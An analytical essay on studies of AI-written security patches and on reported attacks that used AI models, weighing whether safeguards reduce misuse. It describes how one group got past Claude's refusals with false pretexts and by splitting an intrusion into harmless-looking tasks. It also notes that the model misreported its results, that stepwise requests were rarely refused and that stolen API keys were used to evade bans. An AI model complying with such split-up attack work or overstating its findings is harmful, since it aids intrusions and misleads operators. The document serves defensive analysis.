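OpenAI argues in its account of the Linux search that automatic patch writing is now "essential". Patch the Planet's backlog suggests the same, provided that the patches work. Three groups have studied whether such patches do. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password asked two models to repair difficult recent flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) uses flaws that the organisers of DARPA's contest had planted. Trail of Bits examined changes that maintainers had already accepted, and Exame reports the results.

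| Study | What it examined | Human review before the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6,080 patches for six flaws | None | 26.0% fully sound; 20.1% closed the flaw but changed other behaviour; 53.9% left it open, added a new one or both |
| Team Atlanta | 630 patches for 63 crashes | None | About 71% correct with the best set-up, 57% with the weakest |
| Trail of Bits | More than 130 accepted changes | By engineers and maintainers | 21 regressions |

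1Password chose flaws, including Copy Fail, whose repair involves several files or functions. It also chose recent flaws so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each produced 540 patches per flaw, with different tools and instructions. 1Password excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the official patch. It had expected a success rate above 67%.

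Some of the instructions were deliberately wrong about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. Even with correct information, only 31% of patches were sound, and the share fell to 15% with incorrect information. A bad vulnerability report can therefore mislead the model that a maintainer asks for help, as well as waste the maintainer's time.

More than a third of the patches that closed a flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, a programming toolkit, an attacker could send text that the program would run as code. Both models often blocked the characters used in the example attack, but an attacker may find a harmful input without them. The proper repair is to replace the component that runs the text with a restricted one.

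An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, four attempts produce about one sound patch for roughly $10. Working out which of the four patches is sound costs more than generating them.

Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". It counted 21 regressions (things that stopped working after a change) in changes that an engineer had worked on and a maintainer had accepted. Sixteen affected what the program does, one slowed it down, and four broke the build or the tests. None weakened a security protection. At most 16% of the changes caused a regression, and the share is lower if any change caused more than one.

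Both results can hold for the same model, because 1Password measured patches before review and Trail of Bits measured those that passed it. If a model writes 100 patches, 26 of them sound, reviewers might accept all 26 and reject 93% of the other 74. About five faulty patches would then get through, making up 16% of the 31 accepted. The comparison is loose, because a patch that fixes only part of a flaw fails 1Password's test but isn't a regression.

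Trail of Bits has a stake in its study's findings. It runs Patch the Planet as OpenAI's partner, received one of OpenAI's first cybersecurity grants in April, and sells the kind of expert review that the study supports. It also evaluated its own work. But it published 21 faults in changes it had helped to make, and its basic objection is fair, since a careful project wouldn't merge a security patch that nobody had read.

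1Password accepted part of the criticism in an October update, acknowledging that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back and asking whether stronger checks would change the result. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a harsher critique on the personal blog flyingpenguin, claims that the automatic grader was wrong about one time in three. If so, the 26% could be far from the true figure. The post concedes that even such a grader could detect the large effect of good and bad guidance.

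The blog's better point is that 1Password's 26% and its other figures have no human result to compare against. People get these patches wrong too. The blog says that kernel developers merged a fix with a counting error, and that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one of their own that let a user crash the program. Two anecdotes don't give an error rate for people, so these studies can't show whether AI writes worse security patches than maintainers do.

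Team Atlanta's agents did much better than 1Password's, despite using older models from February 2026. Their task was easier, though, because the contest's flaws were not chosen to be hard to repair, and each agent got the input that caused the crash, up to three attempts, and the error messages after a failure. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the even older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly repaired 52% of the same flaws, so such agents are improving. But the difficulty of the flaw and the amount of feedback seem to matter more than a few months of progress.

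Even with the best set-up, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Team Atlanta found these by reading all 630 by hand. Most often the patch stopped the crash but changed what the program normally does. In other cases it treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the mistake was in the calculation of its size. Having a model choose among patches from three different agents gave better results than relying on one agent. This could reduce the number of bad patches reviewers have to read, but it takes three times as much computing.

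Maintainers may also reject a patch that is correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, mostly ordinary repairs rather than security fixes. They would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests, in some cases because of code quality. That is a reasonable ground for refusal, since maintainers have to maintain the code for years.

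The models are more dependable when they report flaws, at least if people check the reports. Of the 88 issues that maintainers assessed in the November review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, they confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI does not state in its summary how many issues were still waiting for an assessment or how many of the confirmed ones had a fix. The confirmed issues may include ordinary bugs, which made up most of what curl received from Anthropic's scanner.

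ENISA's earlier work with OpenAI's models was much smaller and included fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. The most serious of its four findings was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker who obtained an old link could reset the password and take over the account. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that ENISA negotiated for months to get access to the models.

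## Attacks that used AI models, and whether the measures reduce them

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

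### How GTG-1002 used Claude

A person began each attack by entering a target. Software that the group had built around Claude then split the work into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. These copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. After a break-in, they collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing.

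The operators approved the step from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work overall. It inferred this from the number and speed of requests rather than by counting tasks, and the figure probably leaves out the effort of building the software. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

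Claude's trained refusals failed because the operators falsely told it that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. They also hid what the tasks were for. Each task was small and looked legitimate by itself, and no copy of the model received the whole plan.

Account monitoring worked better, although the attack went on for a long time before triggering detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. By the time the attack was detected, the group seems to have passed its access to some victims' systems to other teams. Banning the group's accounts doesn't remove that access,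 so the warning probably mattered more for those victims.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers, that let others recognise it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these indicators, other organisations could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, and that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. BleepingComputer quotes a researcher who dismissed the announcement as "marketing guff". It asked for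 technical details and got no answer.

The criticism most weakens the claims that rest only on Anthropic's records. The company has published no evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and nobody outside it can recalculate the 80–90% figure. The claim that attackers used Claude to break into real organisations is easier to believe because it required Anthropic to admit that Claude's safeguards had failed, though Anthropic also used the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude.

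Anthropic's next long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was easier to check. It lists indicators for several groups, and Microsoft had independently described one of the methods in July, an attack on hotel guests through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Microsoft's description doesn't confirm what AI contributed, though.

### Cases from 2026

The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and says that they are not typical.

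| Group, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | Main use of AI | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 government, defence and diplomatic organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Running phishing campaigns; rebuilding malware until security products stopped detecting it | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Exploring victims' systems and extracting data | Over a terabyte from one provider; sign-in tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours |
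| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month; personal data of students |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Writing exploits and building a search engine for stolen personal data | Internal access to at least 14 |
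| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, among others | Repeating one successful attack with small changes | Keys to several companies' models; no access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its headline from Anthropic's main conclusion, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had. Five selected cases are weak evidence for that. These attackers already had some skill, and they got much more done with AI. ShinyHunters was already notorious for large thefts, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

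The attacks were familiar ones that used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Anthropic also distinguishes how autonomously a model acted from how much damage the attack did, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A safeguard that detects only agents working alone would miss those break-ins.

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to write an exploit for a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google found the flaw and told the vendor, which has since released a patch. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the plan. Those mistakes may have prevented as many break-ins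 as the patch did.

The attack on Hugging Face in July doesn't belong with these cases, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out.

### What would show a reduction

A measure reduces misuse if attackers do less damage with it in place than they would have done without it. The count has to include attackers who switch to another tool:

reduction = damage without the measure − (damage by attackers who get past it + damage by attackers who switch)

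Suppose criminals use a company's model for 1,000 attempted intrusions a year, and 10% succeed. A new safeguard blocks 800 of the attempts. The criminals give up on 200 of these and make the other 600 with a weaker model, which succeeds 6% of the time. The 200 unblocked attempts lead to 20 break-ins and the 600 made with the weaker model lead to 36, so the total falls from 100 to 56, or by 44%. The company could still truthfully report that its safeguard blocks 80% of attempts to use its model for intrusions.

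Nobody can observe the damage that would have happened without a measure, so researchers need a comparison group. OpenAI's pilot for water utilities could supply one. If more utilities applied than OpenAI could take, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare break-ins a year later between the utilities it chose and those it didn't. But break-ins are rare, so the groups would have to be large. If 2% of utilities suffer one each year and the programme halves that, each group would need about 2,300 utilities for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a big part of why such evidence doesn't exist. A developer that wanted it would have to plan the comparison before handing out the credits.

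### The evidence so far

Refusal and jailbreak tests are the easiest evidence to get and the furthest from actual attacks. Astra refused far more jailbreak requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that its training changed its answers to those requests. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models from mid-2025 on eight attacks that a novice might try, each split into harmless-looking steps. The models rarely refused when given one step at a time. GTG-1002 exploited the same weakness, so a high refusal rate for whole requests is little evidence of how a model will respond to an attacker who divides the work.

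Account bans give some evidence about real attackers. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Bans rise when misuse increases or detection improves, so a higher figure next year could mean either. The number of bans also doesn't show what the people behind the accounts did afterwards.

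Incident counts come closer to measuring the outcome because they include all attackers, whatever tools they use. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*). Rapid7 attributes part of the increase to AI and automation but doesn't say how much. Counts of published exploits are less reliable because they include code that doesn't work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 published exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, but part of the increase was AI-generated and much of that code didn't work (TechTarget, *News brief*).

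The time from disclosure to exploitation has also shortened. In Rapid7's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, so the slowest cases sped up most. Google Cloud's figure of minus 7 days is not comparable because it measures the gap between exploitation and the patch. The Zero Day Clock gives an average of under 20 hours. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites this figure but warns that it might not be very relevant.

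More recent evidence supports this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. In October, somebody tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in a language that runs much of the web, four days before the official patch (The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, secrecy during coordinated disclosure protects users much less than it used to.

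None of this shows that the measures failed. Most of the figures are from 2025, before Glasswing and Daybreak began, and attackers might have been even faster without safeguards. A programme that helps defenders can also make this statistic worse, because its patches reveal flaws to attackers.

### Controlled studies

Controlled studies offer the strongest evidence of how much models help attackers, because they compare people with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned, in which 157 participants attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. A randomly chosen half had access to models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

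The researchers found little effect from AI that they could distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, though this could also be chance. The trial was too small to support much firmer conclusions. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 22 points, so the 18-point gain could be real without being statistically significant.

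The trial also gives a rare measurement of how refusals affect people trying to carry out an attack. Half of the 78 people with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals slowed them down, but the trial had no group using a model without refusals, so it can't show whether refusals stopped anyone.

Its reassuring result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that needed no security knowledge. The participants in the earlier trial had eight hours with a chatbot. The new test had no human participants, and the practice systems had no active defences. One model also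 saved time by using what another had left on the target. Still, the researchers reasonably conclude that novices can now attempt attacks that were beyond them a year earlier.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different pattern from a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the company that ran the contest also analysed the results. If the pattern is real, safeguards should focus less on complete beginners and more on competent criminals, who are also better at getting around them.

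### How attackers switch

An attacker who loses an account can often continue with someone else's. The activist GTG-50029 worked for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Identity checks don't prevent this, because the name on the account is real. Anthropic also says groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

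Open-weight models are the more lasting alternative, since no developer can ban anyone from using them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed models by release date. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. Its lag in the network was longer than the headline range of 4 to 7 months, because it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then.

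AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lead has narrowed. Switching also saves money. At list prices, one long attempt on the network costs about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

The gap may be wider for the skills that led developers to restrict their models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't hinder the testers. An attacker can therefore switch to an open-weight model today for routine work, but may have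 to wait longer than seven months for one that can write a new browser exploit.

Criminals' behaviour in 2026 also suggests that open-weight models were not yet good enough for them. They went to the trouble of stealing access to Claude, and a black market for that access developed. This evidence is one-sided because Anthropic sees only the people who chose Claude, so criminals who had moved to GLM-5.2 would not appear in its report.

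Restricting access to a model may also slow the development of alternatives to it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this with Claude since February, and that three US agencies, including CISA, issued a joint warning about the practice in September. If cyber skills transfer this way, limiting who can query a model makes those skills harder to copy. Anthropic did find one case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, so restricting access doesn't fully prevent distillation.

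### Four to seven months, and what gets fixed in them

If attackers catch up within months, the value of a restriction depends on how much defenders fix before then. Patch the Planet gives a rough idea of how quickly fixes are made. Trail of Bits reports that about four months after the programme began, maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 of its 2,055 findings (23%).

For a first estimate, suppose that the engineers had reported every finding on the first day and that maintainers fix the same share of what remains each month. Then

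share fixed after t months = 1 − 0.77^(t ÷ 4)

This gives 23% after four months and 37% after seven, and it would take almost 11 months to fix half.

That estimate is too pessimistic, because findings kept arriving and the newest had been open for only days. If they arrived evenly over the four months, the average finding was two months old, and fixing 23% of them implies a monthly rate about twice as high. At that rate, maintainers would fix 42% of a batch within four months and 62% within seven. The true rate is probably between the two estimates, since Trail of Bits seems to have reported more findings early on.

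Users must also install the fixes. If that takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, a fix arrives in time only if it is accepted at least 43 days before attackers catch up.

| Attackers catch up after | Findings with an accepted fix by then | Findings whose fix is also installed, at 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23–42% | 16–30% |
| 7 months | 37–62% | 31–53% |

Even a seven-month lead would therefore leave around half of the findings unfixed or with new fixes not yet installed, and a four-month lead would leave most of them that way. These estimates are uncertain because Trail of Bits doesn't date the counts on its dashboard, which makes the four months approximate, and because the pace may drop once an engineer's week with a project is over. But the findings vary in severity, and if maintainers fix the dangerous ones first, they remove a larger share of the risk than of the findings.

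By the same calculation, doubling the lead from 3.5 months to 7 would raise the share fixed by about as much as doubling the speed of repair. A developer can't do much about the lead, which depends on its competitors, but it can pay for engineers to speed up repair.

### Do the measures help?

The best evidence that the measures reduce attacks concerns the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers, although criminals tried to get access. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and could have missed some misuse. Mythos also had few users, and Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks. But if the stronger models had been easy to misuse, attackers would probably not have kept using weaker versions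 of Claude.

There is also some evidence that detection and repair work. Monitoring ended GTG-1002's use of the accounts Anthropic found, and led to warnings for victims. Google's discovery led to a patch for a flaw that criminals had planned to exploit widely. Unlike a refusal, a repair protects against every attacker, including those who have switched to another model. Mozilla's 271 fixes from its work with Mythos Preview will still protect Firefox users when an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

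The strongest argument against the measures is that attackers did damage despite them. Every misuse of Claude in the table above involved a generally available model with safeguards. Withholding Mythos didn't protect the victims, because the attackers didn't need it. They mostly used stolen passwords and known weaknesses, which matches Rapid7's findings. In 44% of the incidents Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the attacker got in through a valid account that lacked multi-factor authentication, compared with 25% that began with a software flaw. If those proportions still hold, fixing every software flaw would close the entry point in a quarter of such incidents.

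VulnCheck found that attackers exploited less than 1% of known flaws in 2025. At that rate, fewer than five of Patch the Planet's 472 fixes would have prevented an attack. This estimate probably understates the fixes' value, because the programme chooses important software and attackers may exploit more flaws now that exploits are easier to write. Even a few fixes could also be valuable if one of them repaired a flaw as serious as Copy Fail.

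I find the case for restricting the strongest models more convincing than the case for refusals in ordinary ones. GTG-1002 got past such refusals by persuasion, and open-weight models have hardly any.

Paying for repairs is the best-justified measure because a fix still works after attackers change tools, but so far it has closed only a minority of the flaws that the funded searches found. No published count shows that attacks have fallen since these programmes began.
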